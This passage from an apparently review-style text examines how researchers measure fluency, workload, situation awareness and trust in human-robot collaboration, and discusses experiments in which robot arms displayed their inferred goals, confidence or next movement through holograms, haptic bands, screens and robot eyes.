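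People's ratings of fluency don't reliably match measured timing. Hoffman showed viewers a simulated team, and functional delay had the strongest correlation with their ratings of fluency. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) repeated this approach with films of a real robot and about 50 viewers for each measure. Most ratings did not change with the timing. The clearest exception was that viewers rated the team as more fluent when the partners were active together more and idle together less. The Bayes factor for this effect was 18, meaning the data were 18 times as likely if those films made a difference as if they made none.

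Those viewers only watched, and may have cared less about a delay than someone who had to wait through it. But *Haptic Communication in Human-Human and Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (Allen, Rogers and Short, 2025) found no significant correlation between task time and rated fluency among 34 people who had just moved a board with a human or robot partner. A display could therefore save time without making the work feel smoother, or make it feel smoother without saving time.

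### Questionnaires about workload, awareness and trust

Researchers mostly measure workload with the NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100, with poor performance at the high end. In the original version, participants also compare the six items in all 15 possible pairs and choose which item in each pair contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses an item becomes its weight.

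| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

With these invented answers, the weighted score is (350 + 240 + 150 + 80 + 30 + 0)/15, or about 57. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, called the raw TLX, which here is 270/6 = 45. The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. Suppose a display lowers the builder's frustration by 20 points, because she knows why the arm has stopped, but raises mental demand by 20, because she has to read it. The raw score stays at 45, while the weighted score rises to about 61. Neither total shows that frustration fell while mental demand rose, so it is worth reporting the six ratings separately.

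The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, has a short version with three ratings. Participants rate how much attention the situation demanded (*D*), how much they could supply (*S*) and how well they understood it (*U*), and the score is

*SA* = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

On a seven-point scale, a builder who answers *U* = 5, *D* = 5 and *S* = 4 scores 4. If the task becomes less busy and *D* drops to 3, her score rises to 6, even though she understands the arm no better. She may also misjudge how well she understands it. Endsley's alternative, SAGAT, avoids this problem. The experimenter freezes the task, asks questions such as "Which piece will the arm pick up next?" and checks the answers against the facts.

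Trust scales vary in what they cover. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb published one for industrial cobots in 2016, with ten statements about the robot's movement and speed, the safety of working with it, and the reliability of the robot and its gripper. Dragan and colleagues used a three-item scale that included "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time." Answers to the three items agreed closely (Cronbach's α = .91, where 1 means perfect consistency). This shows that the items measure something in common, but not that they measure a sound judgement of the robot.

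Fluency and trust scales also overlap. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Hoffman's eight fluency items include "the robot was untrustworthy" and "the robot was unintelligent". The database's reviewers found that the scale met six of their 13 guidelines for developing a questionnaire, and that its development included no statistical check of whether the items belong together. If a display raises both fluency and trust scores, the two results may partly measure the same thing.

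The Godspeed questionnaire measures general impressions of a robot with pairs of opposite words on five-point scales. Its five parts cover human-likeness, liveliness, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The likeability score doesn't measure whether people can predict what the robot will do. For safety, people rate their own state from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. The last pair runs from good to bad, unlike the other two, so researchers have to reverse its score before averaging the three. Answers of 4, 4 and 2 become 4, 4 and 4, for a safety score of 4.

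Some researchers use single statements instead of longer scales. Participants in the cup-sorting study rated the statement "The experience with the robot made me stressed." Such an item is quick to answer and easy to understand, but a careless answer affects the score more than it would on a longer scale. Researchers can compare the ratings with heart and skin measurements.

None of these trust or impression scores measures how reliable the robot was. Experimenters could easily address this by asking the builder how many of the next ten deliveries she expects to be correct and comparing her answer with the arm's actual record.

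### What people do when they trust a robot

A builder may report that she trusts the robot arm but still check every piece it brings. Researchers can count how often she checks and how often she takes over the robot's part of the job, and measure how far away she stands. Each of these behaviors can have causes other than distrust. Some participants in the tea-making study kept a greater distance when the robot moved erratically, but they complained mainly that they couldn't coordinate with it, not that they felt unsafe.

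Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, tried to infer trust from several behaviours at once. Fourteen people each held a beaker while a robot arm poured coarse salt into it, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. Over 16 rounds, the arm varied its speed, its distance from the person's body and the height from which it poured. From the second round on, participants chose after each round between the new motion and the one they had preferred so far, which gave 210 choices. Sensors recorded head and hand movements and the moment when the person lifted the beaker. A program predicted the choices from those recordings and features of the robot's path, and was right 84% of the time.

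Reaction time and attention to the task contributed most to the predictions. People who paid much less attention to the task when the cobot used a new motion tended to prefer that motion, perhaps because they felt less need to watch. But one participant showed the opposite pattern, so a cobot that applied the average rule to everyone would get some people's preferences wrong.

The 84% figure probably overstates how well the program predicts people's choices. Campagna and colleagues added 630 synthetic examples to the 210 real ones and labelled each synthetic example by a vote of the five most similar real ones. Three quarters of the 840 choices therefore came from a rule, which may be easier for the program to learn than people's actual choices. They report similar but weaker patterns in the real data alone. The method also predicts only which of two motions someone prefers. It doesn't measure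 their absolute level of trust in the arm or show whether the arm deserves that trust.

Measuring trust calibration requires a record of what the robot got right. In a made-up example, the arm makes 100 deliveries, 70 of them the right piece, and the builder uses or rejects each piece.

| Display | Right pieces used (of 70) | Wrong pieces used (of 30) | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 24 | 87 |
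| Honest confidence display | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| Cheerful voice, no information | 69 | 29 | 98 |

The confidence display makes the participant rely on the robot arm less, and she builds 15 fewer wrong pieces into the tower. She uses nearly every wrong piece with the cheerful voice, which makes her rely on the arm more. Her scores on a trust questionnaire would probably be highest with the voice and lowest with the confidence display.

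### How a result can mislead

People often rate a display minutes after seeing one for the first time, when its novelty may please or distract them. A practice round helps, but it can introduce its own bias. In the practice round that Dragan and colleagues included, the robot made direct reaches, which taught people to expect them. Measuring the same people over many rounds is a better safeguard.

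When each person tries several versions, the order can affect the results. If everyone builds first without the display and then with it, practice alone will make the display look useful. Researchers usually address this by counterbalancing, which means giving different people the versions in different orders. Three versions have six possible orders, so 18 participants allow three people per order. Counterbalancing spreads the effect of practice evenly across the versions, but people can still learn a sequence of cups that repeats in every version.

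Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose an experiment tests a display that has no effect, using six TLX ratings, four fluency measures and two trust scores. If each test has a 5% chance of falsely showing a benefit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Researchers can guard against this by naming their main outcome in advance or by using a stricter significance threshold for each test. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, for example, lowers it from .05 to about .004.

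Small samples cause the opposite trouble, because real benefits can fail to reach significance. Imagine that 20 people build a tower with and without a display, and save 4 seconds on average. The savings vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. One common effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average difference divided by that spread:

*d* = 4/10 = 0.4

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size describes how big the benefit is relative to the variation between people, but not how precisely the experiment has measured it. For that, researchers use a confidence interval. The standard error is 10/√20 = 2.24 seconds, and the 95% interval extends about 2.09 standard errors either side of the average:

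4 ± 2.09 × 2.24, or from −0.7 to 8.7 seconds

If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true average saving. This interval includes zero, so the result is "not significant". It also includes savings of more than 8 seconds, so the display may still save time. With 80 people and the same average and spread, *d* would still be 0.4, but the interval would run from 1.8 to 6.2 seconds.

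### What shared-space studies have measured

Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022), in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, reviewed 61 experiments published between 2000 and 2020 in which people shared a workspace with a robot. The experiments that reported a sample size had about 21 participants on average, excluding four unusually large surveys and convention samples. Participants averaged 27 years of age, compared with about 45 for machinery manufacturing workers in the United States. More than 70% of the papers did not describe how participants were trained, and more than 78% did not report participants' experience with collaborative robots, so readers often can't judge how much of a result was due to novelty.

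Trust was the most commonly measured human factor, appearing in 20 of the 61 studies, followed by cognitive workload in 19 and anxiety, which included stress, in 15. Perceived safety and fatigue were the next most common. Questionnaires were the main measure for all of these except fatigue. Thirteen of the 20 trust studies used a trust questionnaire, while only one counted how often people intervened and one tracked their posture. Of the 14 workload studies that used a questionnaire, 12 used the NASA-TLX.

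User uncertainty hardly appears in the review's table of methods, which lists a questionnaire on the robot's predictability once, as an indirect measure of trust. Hopko and colleagues note that many trust questionnaires include questions about predictability or safety. A display that made the arm easier to predict could therefore raise a trust score through those questions without changing how much people relied on the arm.

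The review covers a period before most of the newer displays, and it may have missed experiments that measured only prediction, because its search terms named states such as stress and trust. Even so, there is a gap in the evidence it collected. Most of the experimenters changed something about the robot and recorded how people felt, but few tested whether those feelings changed how well the person and the robot worked together.

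## Shared-table experiments that showed what the robot had inferred

A robot that has to infer what its partner wants will sometimes be wrong, and the partner can easily correct it only if they find out before it acts. In a few experiments with physical robot arms, researchers showed people what the robot had inferred and recorded how they used that information. Each experiment had only 10 to 36 participants, and several had no comparison with a robot that showed nothing. These experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether seeing a robot's decision as it forms helps the person working beside it.

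### Building with an arm that reads gaze

The block task in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange* comes closest to the builder's situation. Its 24 participants sat facing an industrial arm, with other machinery running in the background, and built towers of at least six pieces. When software inferred from their gaze that they wanted a bridge or triangle block, the arm pushed one towards them.

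Each participant built with three versions of the headset display. In the simplest, the headset played a sound when the software had selected a piece. In the middle version, people also saw the continuously updated name of whatever they were looking at, and then a hologram of the selected piece. The arm went to fetch it without waiting for an answer. The fullest version added "accept" and "reject" buttons whenever the piece was on the arm's side of the table, and the arm stayed still until the person had looked at "accept" for two seconds.

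The sound is a stage display, so a builder who hears it knows that the software has finished inferring, but not what it has inferred. The hologram is an inference display and shows what the software inferred, which could be useful because the software made mistakes. Its object detector had an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 means no missed or mislabeled objects.

| Average result | Sound only | Sound and hologram | Hologram and confirmation |
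|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Time from one placement to the next | between the other two | 11.4 s | 16.1 s |
| Time from identification to placement | about 7.6 s | about 7.6 s | 9.4 s |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 |

People worked much faster with the hologram than with the sound alone (*d* = 0.94). Once the software had identified a piece, they took equally long to place it in both versions (*d* = 0.01), so the time saved must have come earlier, while the software was still identifying the piece they wanted. Some participants described moving their head and eyes to direct it to the right piece. Because the hologram showed the piece's name, they could see at once when the software had the wrong one. The display seems to have helped people communicate which piece they wanted more than it helped them predict how the arm would move.

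The confirmation step added 4.7 seconds per piece compared with the hologram alone. The experimenters attributed this to the two-second look at the button, but only 1.8 seconds of the delay came after the software had identified the piece. The other 2.9 seconds must have another cause. Perhaps people rejected wrong identifications and had to start again, or chose more carefully because they knew they would be asked to confirm.

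Differences in workload were small. Ratings for mental demand and frustration were slightly better with the hologram, while physical demand and effort hardly changed. Participants also felt that the situation demanded less of their attention with the hologram than with the sound alone (*d* = 0.54), although they had more to look at. This suggests that reading a display is not always a burden. An unexplained beep may be more tiring than a picture because the listener has to check what it meant.

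The interviews were consistent with these results. Seventeen of the 24 participants expressed mistrust of the sound-only version, and one said that without visual feedback "you must assume that the system is identifying well". Nineteen commented favourably on the information the hologram version gave about the system's status, and 14 did so for the version with confirmation. Nine said that confirming took more mental effort, and ten thought the step unnecessary for such a simple job. But six people found the sound-only version simple to use or quick, though they were slower with it on average.

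The researchers conclude that people preferred the middle version, the hologram, because it showed them what the arm had understood and then let the arm continue working. The measurements support this version well, but the evidence that people preferred it is weaker. In the interviews, eight people named the hologram version as their favourite, three named the version with confirmation and nobody named the sound alone. These counts don't account for the other 13 people.

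Even the simplest version gave feedback, so the experiment can't show how much better any of these displays is than an arm that gives none. It tests whether a more informative signal improves understanding, and whether better understanding goes with faster work and more trust. Participants said they understood the situation better, but the experimenters never checked this by stopping the task to ask what the arm would do next. Nineteen participants had worked with cobots before, so newcomers might have needed more help or had more trouble with the headset.

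### Feeling when the arm takes hold

A hologram is less useful to people who have to keep their eyes on a screw. Yamamoto, Tahara and Wada (2025) tested touch instead in *Effect of presenting robot hand stiffness to human arm*. Sixteen people changed the height of a metal part on a frame, using a robot arm as a third hand. The arm held the part rigidly while the person loosened the screws. When the person took hold of the part and pushed, the arm went slack so that the part could be moved. Once the part had stayed still long enough, the arm stiffened again, and the person could let go and tighten the screws.

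A robot arm looks the same whether it is stiff or slack, so a person may let go of a part too early and drop it, or lose time waiting to be sure. Yamamoto and colleagues showed the person which state the arm was in with a motorised band that squeezed her forearm as the robot arm stiffened and loosened as it went slack. This is a stage display with two states, holding and yielding. The second squeeze also showed an inference, because the robot arm did not know the target height and had to infer from the lack of movement that she had finished.

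Each person worked without the band, with the band synchronized with the arm, and with the band a quarter of a second ahead to allow for human reaction time. After the arm stiffened for the second time, people let go of the part significantly sooner with the band than without it, and sooner still when the band ran ahead. The band also cut total task time by a few seconds, a drop that was significant in three of the four comparisons with the no-band condition and borderline in the fourth (*p* = .050). Running the band ahead of the arm did not reduce total time further.

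Two other intervals didn't change significantly: how soon people began to loosen the screws, and how long the arm took to yield after they grasped the part. Yamamoto and colleagues explain that people could predict fairly easily when loosening could start, because it depended only on the robot's behaviour. The arm yielded in response to the person's push, so the person could probably feel it happen. Only the last change depended on what the arm inferred about the person's actions. The band therefore saved time at the step where people had to guess most, as the theory predicts.

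People dropped the part in six of 32 trials without the band, in none of 32 with the band in step, and in one of 32 with the band ahead. Three of the six drops happened before the screws were loose, at the step where the band had made no difference to speed. Some people without the band were apparently letting go as early as people with it, but before the arm was ready. The single drop with the early signal may be chance, but a signal that comes before the event can lead a quick person to release a part that nothing is holding yet.

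Participants also reported a lower workload and more trust with the band, and in most comparisons less anxiety about dropping the part. Few experiments trace the effect from a clearer signal through faster and safer work to calmer people. However, the result is weaker because everyone practised only with the band on. In the condition without it, they had to manage without a cue they had just learned to use, so some of the band's advantage may reflect the difficulty of losing that cue. Yamamoto and colleagues also replaced the times from failed trials with the average of the successful ones, so the time comparisons leave out any time lost to dropped parts.

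### Steering an arm that is guessing

Some arms share the controls with their users. The person steers with a joystick, the robot infers where she wants to go, and the arm's movement blends her command with the robot's. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, used a fixed blend:

movement = 0.6 × person's command + 0.4 × robot's command

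Suppose a user steers a robot arm up towards the top shelf at 10 centimetres per second, but the robot has inferred that she wants the bottom shelf and steers down at the same speed. If her command gets 60% of the weight and the robot's gets 40%, the arm rises at 6 − 4 = 2 centimetres per second. Without a display of what the robot has inferred, she may blame the joystick for the slow movement.

Ten people used this arm to put away a cup, steer around an obstacle and shelve a bottle of glue. At the same time, they used a mouse to track a moving target in a game on a screen at right angles to the robot, so they couldn't watch both at once. They tried four kinds of feedback. A window on the computer screen listed the probability the robot assigned to each goal and printed a message when the robot needed help. A headset drew the arm's possible paths in the air, with the more likely ones in brighter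 orange. A wristband squeezed and buzzed when the robot needed guidance, in a pattern that suggested moving up or down, or left or right. The fourth kind combined the headset and the wristband.

The wristband had to stay quiet until the robot's doubt began to matter. Mullen and colleagues measured how critical a moment was by comparing the robot's planned action with the best action for each possible goal:

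*C* = Σ *b*(*g*) · [*Q*(best action for *g*) − *Q*(robot's action)]

Here *b*(*g*) is the probability the robot gives to goal *g*, and *Q* is the value of an action if *g* is the true goal. *Q* was set to minus the squared distance that would remain after the action. For example, suppose two equally likely shelves are one unit above and one unit below the gripper, and the arm moves half a unit per step. While the shelves are still 10 units away, steering between them brings the arm almost as close to the right shelf as heading straight for it would, and *C* is about 0.05. Once the arm is level with the shelves, a step towards one is a step away from the other, so its best compromise is to stay put. The remaining squared distance is then 1, when the right step would have cut it to 0.25, so *C* is 0.75. A threshold between these two values of *C* produces an alert only when the arm arrives.

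Steering time with the headset alone was not significantly different from steering time with the computer screen (*p* = .55) or the wristband (*p* = .93). Mullen and colleagues had expected the headset to reduce it, because people would see when the robot had understood. People spent less time steering with the headset and wristband together than with any of the three alone (*p* < .01). They also scored higher in the game whenever they wore the wristband, presumably because they could stop checking on the robot until it alerted them.

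This experiment tests the first step, whether people notice the signal. A picture of what the robot has inferred helps only while someone is looking at it, and a buzz gets attention but carries little detail. The builder watching a wobbling pillar can miss the picture, as can the people playing the game.

The combination also had the highest "teaching efficiency", but that result adds less than it seems to, because shorter steering tends to raise the score. Mullen and colleagues divided the robot's final confidence in the right goal by the time spent steering. A person who brings the robot to 90% in three seconds scores 0.3 per second, while one who gives up at 80% after two seconds scores 0.4. The study also had no condition without feedback, and some participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have worsened the headset's results.

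### Correcting an arm that is learning

The review by Habibian and colleagues ends with an experiment that did include a condition in which the robot arm had no display. Twelve people taught the arm to fit the legs of a chair by physically correcting its movements. The arm started with a deliberately incomplete model of the task and sometimes reached well wide of the target leg.

The robot measured its confidence by training several copies of its model from different random starting points. It counted as confident if the copies agreed on the next movement and unsure if they diverged. A computer screen showed the robot's intent as spheres at the places it had learned to reach, green where it was confident and red where it was unsure. In another version, a headset overlaid the spheres on the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the person when the arm came near a sphere where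 the robot was unsure.

Without a display, people misread which chair leg the arm was working on in 35% of cases. For instance, they would pull it towards the right-hand leg when it had been reaching for the left-hand one, which taught it about the wrong part of the job. With either display, nobody made this mistake. Habibian and colleagues identified these mistakes from people's corrections, not from what they said, so this is a direct behavioural test of whether a display reduces guessing. The 35% probably applies only to robots that reach this inaccurately, because a more accurate reach would have shown which leg the arm was working on.

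Displays that helped people read what the robot had inferred also helped them teach it. After the corrections, the arm placed the legs with significantly less error if its teacher had seen a display, and with the least error if she had used the headset and wristband. Trust was significantly higher with the screen than without a display, but the increase with the headset and wristband was not significant, even though the arm was most accurate with them. Several people disliked the heavy headset, and the discomfort may have affected how they rated the robot. Some found the screen distracting because they had to look away from the arm to read it.

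One way to avoid both problems is to convey the information through the robot's movement. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, programmed a joystick-controlled arm to favour movements that fit only the goal it had inferred, even if they were slightly less direct. In a simulation with 20 people and a test of a real arm with 15, users understood better which goal the robot had inferred and put less effort into control than with ordinary assistance. This works only while the arm is moving, so it can't help a builder who is looking at a still one.

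### Showing how sure the robot is

The red and green spheres showed confidence at two levels. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) displayed confidence as a quantity and studied how this affected people's choices. Their 36 participants worked in a laboratory mock-up of a packing station at a pill factory, where an accident had supposedly spoiled some of the stock. For each package, a robot arm picked up a suspect box, showed its confidence that the pills were sound, and packed the box. The participant added a box of good pills and then decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

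Half the participants read the arm's confidence from a small screen on its gripper, which showed 100 pill boxes, some of them lit. The other half had to read it from the arm's movement. Before picking up a box, the arm hovered for 6 × (1 − *c*) seconds, where *c* is its confidence, then took 10 − 5*c* seconds to carry the box to the package. At 19% confidence it hovered for 4.9 seconds and travelled for 9.1, while at 95% it hovered for 0.3 seconds and travelled for 5.3.

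People used the confidence the arm displayed when deciding which packages to ship. Out of ten packages, they shipped 8.4 on average when the arm always showed 100%, 7.2 when it mostly showed 90% or more, and 1.9 when it mostly showed 25% or less. Schömbs and colleagues had put two packages with the opposite level of confidence in each of the two mixed batches, so someone who followed the signal for every package would have shipped eight from the high-confidence batch and two from the low-confidence one, close to what people did.

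The form of the display also affected how many packages people shipped, with an average of 7.0 per batch for those who watched the movement and 4.7 for those who watched the screen. Many in the screen group set themselves a confidence cut-off, often around 90% or 95%, while the movement group mostly saw the arm as either confident or not. This fits an earlier online check, in which raters matched the screen's icons to the right level of confidence 79% of the time and the movements 67% of the time.

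In the batch where the arm always showed 100% confidence, only 7 of the 18 people in the screen group shipped all ten packages, compared with 12 of the 18 in the movement group. Six people in the screen group changed a decision about a package, and nobody in the movement group did. Several people in the screen group found the unbroken row of perfect scores suspicious, and one said that "the robot seemed too confident". The movement group took the same confidence as a sign that the arm was working normally.

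Overall trust did not differ significantly between levels of robot confidence or kinds of display, but people shipped far fewer packages when the arm's confidence was low. That is a sensible response to a robot that displays its uncertainty, and a trust questionnaire alone would not have measured it.

The experiment tests whether people understand a confidence display and act on it. It can't show whether they relied on the arm to the right extent, because the arm never examined any pills. The experimenters chose the confidence values and counted shipping as correct only when the arm showed 100%. With no real defects, nobody could learn whether a 95% confidence rating was right 95% of the time. People who doubted a series of 100% ratings may have been reasonable, even though the scoring treated their doubt as a mistake. Participants could also be cautious without penalty by sending a package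 for testing. Every participant saw some sign of confidence, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged the packages without one.

### Giving reasons

The evidence on giving reasons comes from an online experiment rather than a shared table. In it, 67 people watched videos of a cobot assembling interlocking parts and tried to teach it rules it lacked about the order of assembly. They could ask why it had picked a part. One version of the cobot replied only that it was programmed to. The other listed the parts already in place and the parts that could come next. If the list included a part too early, a participant could see which rule was missing.

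Forty-two people saw only one version of the cobot's replies. Of the 21 whose version gave reasons, 18 taught the cobot every missing rule without a mistake, compared with 9 of the 21 whose version gave none. The two groups' ratings of trust and of the explanations did not differ. The other 25 people saw both versions side by side and rated the one with reasons higher on trust and explanation.

This study tests whether understanding a robot helps people make better decisions about it. Nobody was within reach of the arm, so the study provides no evidence about collisions or the strain of working near the arm. The experimenters also discarded the sessions of people who never asked why, so the benefit applies to people who want an explanation enough to request it, which a builder holding a pillar in each hand may not. It is also unclear whether higher trust was an improvement, since the cobot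 could not finish the job until someone corrected it.

### Too little and too much

Most of these experiments changed several things at once, such as the amount of information and the device that carried it. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a joystick while it inferred which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The inference and assistance worked the same way in every version that had them, and only the feedback changed. A tablet or a synthetic voice gave either the robot's best guess alone or that guess with its confidence in the alternatives. Another version gave assistance without feedback, a condition the gaze experiment had lacked, and one gave no assistance.

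With feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the person's real one significantly better than with silent assistance, and people made fewer corrections. The feedback versions did not use better inference software. People could see or hear when the robot had inferred the wrong object, and presumably steered in a way that corrected it sooner. The hologram in the block task seems to have worked in the same way. In both cases the display made the robot's inferences about the person more accurate and also helped the person understand the robot. Because Belsare and colleagues included a silent version, their result is the better evidence that showing an inference works better than hiding it, at least for someone who is operating the controls throughout.

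Showing the robot's full set of beliefs did not consistently improve the match or people's trust. People's preferences depended on whether they were putting drinks and mustard bottles on two shelves or picking three items for recycling out of a cluttered group of six.

| Preferred version | Shelving | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, all candidates with confidence | 52% | 16% |
| Screen, best guess only | 24% | 48% |
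| Voice, best guess only | 12% | 16% |
| Voice, likely candidates with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Silent assistance | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

About half the participants preferred the full display when they had only two kinds of object to tell apart, and about half preferred a single box around one object when the table was cluttered. Each participant accounts for about four percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little, but nine fewer people chose the full display in the second task than in the first. Participants also knew which version they were using, and may have favoured the one that looked most advanced when the task left them attention to spare.

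Extra detail causes the most trouble in speech. A sentence giving the robot's confidence in both a bottle and a cup takes about 20 words, or roughly eight seconds at an ordinary pace, and the person may have steered elsewhere before it ends. She can ignore extra boxes on a screen more easily than the second half of a sentence.

In these experiments, a signal gave too little information when it left out what the robot had inferred. The beep in the block task left this out, and so did the chair-building arm that only moved. Too much information is harder to define by quantity. In the block task, the confirmation version showed people almost the same information as the hologram version. The main difference was that they had to answer before the arm would fetch a bridge or a triangle, and they worked more slowly. At the packing station, perfect scores were no more detailed than lower ones but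 caused more second thoughts.

Whether a robot should ask before acting depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Suppose that answering takes the builder 2 seconds and that fetching the wrong piece wastes 10. Asking every time saves time only if the arm would otherwise be wrong more than one time in five. If a hologram showed her which piece the arm had chosen, and she could redirect it with a glance as it set off, a mistake might waste only 4 seconds. Asking would then save time only if the arm would otherwise be wrong more than half the time. A clear display of what the robot has inferred makes mistakes quicker to correct, so a confirmation step saves less time.

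Eighteen of the 24 people in the block task said, in effect, that if a wrong movement could hurt someone, they would feel safer being able to accept or reject each action, even if that slowed the work. But they were imagining dangerous work. In the block task itself, the arm moved at a quarter of a metre per second, and an observer stood by with an emergency stop button.

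## Experiments that showed the robot's next movement

Experiments with intent displays give only indirect evidence about the full claim, because these displays show a robot's decision only once it has been made. The experiments can show whether people use advance notice of a movement and whether it makes them faster or more at ease, but not whether it helps to know that a robot is still undecided.

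### Planning around the robot's choice

Advance notice helps most when a person has to choose what to do before the robot moves. In *Mixed-Reality (MR) Enhanced Human–Robot Collaboration* (2025), ten people assembled two toy planes, one red and one blue, with a two-armed cobot. They had to pick up two parts before the robot started and finish one colour before beginning the other. Anyone who picked parts that didn't fit the robot's plan lost close to a minute.

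Participants first worked without a display, then with four headset displays in varying order. The simplest coloured the parts the robot was about to take. The second added straight lines from the grippers to those parts, the third animated the grippers' path, and the fourth animated the full upcoming movement of both arms. Each display ran before the robot moved, then disappeared when the work began, so participants had to remember what they had seen.

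Without a display, four of the ten people made the best first choice, three a middling one and three the worst. Those choices meant that the first step would take at least 14, 68 or 73 seconds, so the average minimum was

0.4 × 14 + 0.3 × 68 + 0.3 × 73 ≈ 48 seconds.

With each of the displays, all ten people chose the right parts, and the minimum time was 11 or 12 seconds. Most of the potential time saving therefore came from picking the right parts, and colouring them was enough for that. People wasted the least time beyond the minimum with the full-arm animation, a median of 2 seconds. This was significantly less than with the lines or the gripper animation, but not significantly less than with the simple colouring (*p* = .34).

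The round without a display always came first, which weakens the comparison between it and the rounds with displays. Participants had done the job once before they saw any display, and the six who chose badly that time might have chosen better the second time without help. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the four displays. The full-arm animation had the highest average ratings for fluency, predictability and comfort, but the other three displays often scored no better for safety than having no display.

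Most participants also kept a larger minimum distance from the grippers with three of the four displays than without one. The researchers suspect that the headset narrowed people's side vision and made them cautious. However, most participants spent longer within 15 centimetres of the robot when they had a display, so the two measures of closeness gave conflicting results. Closeness is also ambiguous because it can mean comfort or carelessness.

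### Eyes and arrows on a cobot

*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether an intent display reduces guessing. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch ran the same experiment twice, with 42 people each time. Participants faced an industrial cobot whose arm reached for one of six coloured squares. In each run, a screen on the robot showed 14 people abstract eyes looking at the target, 14 people arrows pointing to it, and 14 people nothing.

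The signal appeared one second before the arm began a six-second reach. Participants tapped the matching square on a tablet as soon as they could tell where the arm was going. Answering sooner gave them more time for a memory task with geometric shapes. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when they first looked at the correct square.

| Average time | Eyes | Arrows | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the target, first study | 2.51 s | 2.93 s | 3.27 s |
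| First look at the target, second study | 2.48 s | 2.59 s | 3.04 s |
| Correct prediction, first study | 3.71 s | 4.08 s | 4.36 s |
| Correct prediction, second study | 3.58 s | 3.80 s | 4.15 s |

These averages include some trials after the experimenters had made the signals fail. Just before the failure, people with the eyes predicted the target 0.89 seconds sooner than people without a signal in the first study and 0.72 seconds sooner in the second, and both differences were significant. The advantage of arrows over no signal was significant only when the researchers pooled the two studies' trials from before the failure. People were right about 95% of the time in every group except the eyes group in the first study, which scored 88%. A few people in that group may have answered too early because of the eyes.

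Even with the eyes, people took more than three and a half seconds to answer, by which time the arm was already moving, although they could have answered from the eyes alone before it started. Most of them probably used the eyes as a hint about where to look, then waited for the arm to confirm it. In the first study, ten of the 14 people in the eyes group said they always or often used the signal, compared with five of the 14 in the arrows group. The eyes may therefore have worked better partly because people were more willing to use them.

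Faster guesses did not clearly improve performance on the memory task. People who predicted sooner did better on it, but the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. The workload ratings may be unreliable because the samples were small. In the first study, the average rating was highest with the eyes (63 out of 100) and lowest without a signal (55). In the second, which used the same procedure, the order was reversed, with 57 for the eyes and 67 for no signal.

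In an earlier experiment, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), the researchers did not tell the 42 participants what the eyes and arrows meant. The eyes drew people's gaze to the target sooner, but neither eyes nor arrows significantly improved prediction or trust, and many participants said they rarely used the signals. For the later studies, the researchers explained and demonstrated the signals, exaggerated the difference between near and far targets, and made the eyes jump straight to the target instead of first following the arm. They made these changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most.

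Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, found that 39 people could easily read arrows, human eyes and two designs of robot eyes on a computer screen, but that was evidently not enough to make people rely on such signals beside a moving robot arm.

The participants also never reached into the robot's space, as people in a shared workspace would. They rested their chins on a support, with two tables between them and the robot. The experiments show that people can guess a movement sooner, but they did not test whether people would then keep their hands clear of it.

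### When the signal is wrong

Midway through both of the 2026 studies, the eyes and arrows indicated the wrong square on two trials in a row. Over the next six trials, people in both signal groups took significantly longer to predict the target than they had before the errors. In those trials, the eyes group was no longer significantly faster than the group without a signal. Eye tracking suggested that people, especially those in the eyes group, now relied more on watching the arm.

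After the errors, the signal groups were not significantly slower than people who had never had a signal, so the lasting effect of the errors was mostly to remove the signal's benefit. But the analysis compared the six trials before the errors with the six after them, and left out the two misleading trials themselves, when a person working within the arm's reach would have been in most danger.

Trust changed much more than speed. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted the system and could rely on it.

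| Average trust | Eyes | Arrows | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, before the errors | 3.75 | 4.14 | 3.75 |
| First study, after the errors | 2.36 | 3.18 | 3.89 |
| First study, after 12 more correct trials | 3.39 | 3.93 | 3.96 |
| Second study, before the errors | 3.82 | 3.96 | 3.64 |
| Second study, after the errors | 2.54 | 3.14 | 3.79 |
| Second study, after 12 more correct trials | 3.36 | 3.93 | 3.64 |

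By the second of these ratings, the signals had been right in 24 of 26 trials (92%), but trust in the robot with eyes had fallen by more than a point. After another 12 correct trials, trust had recovered and was not significantly lower than before the errors.

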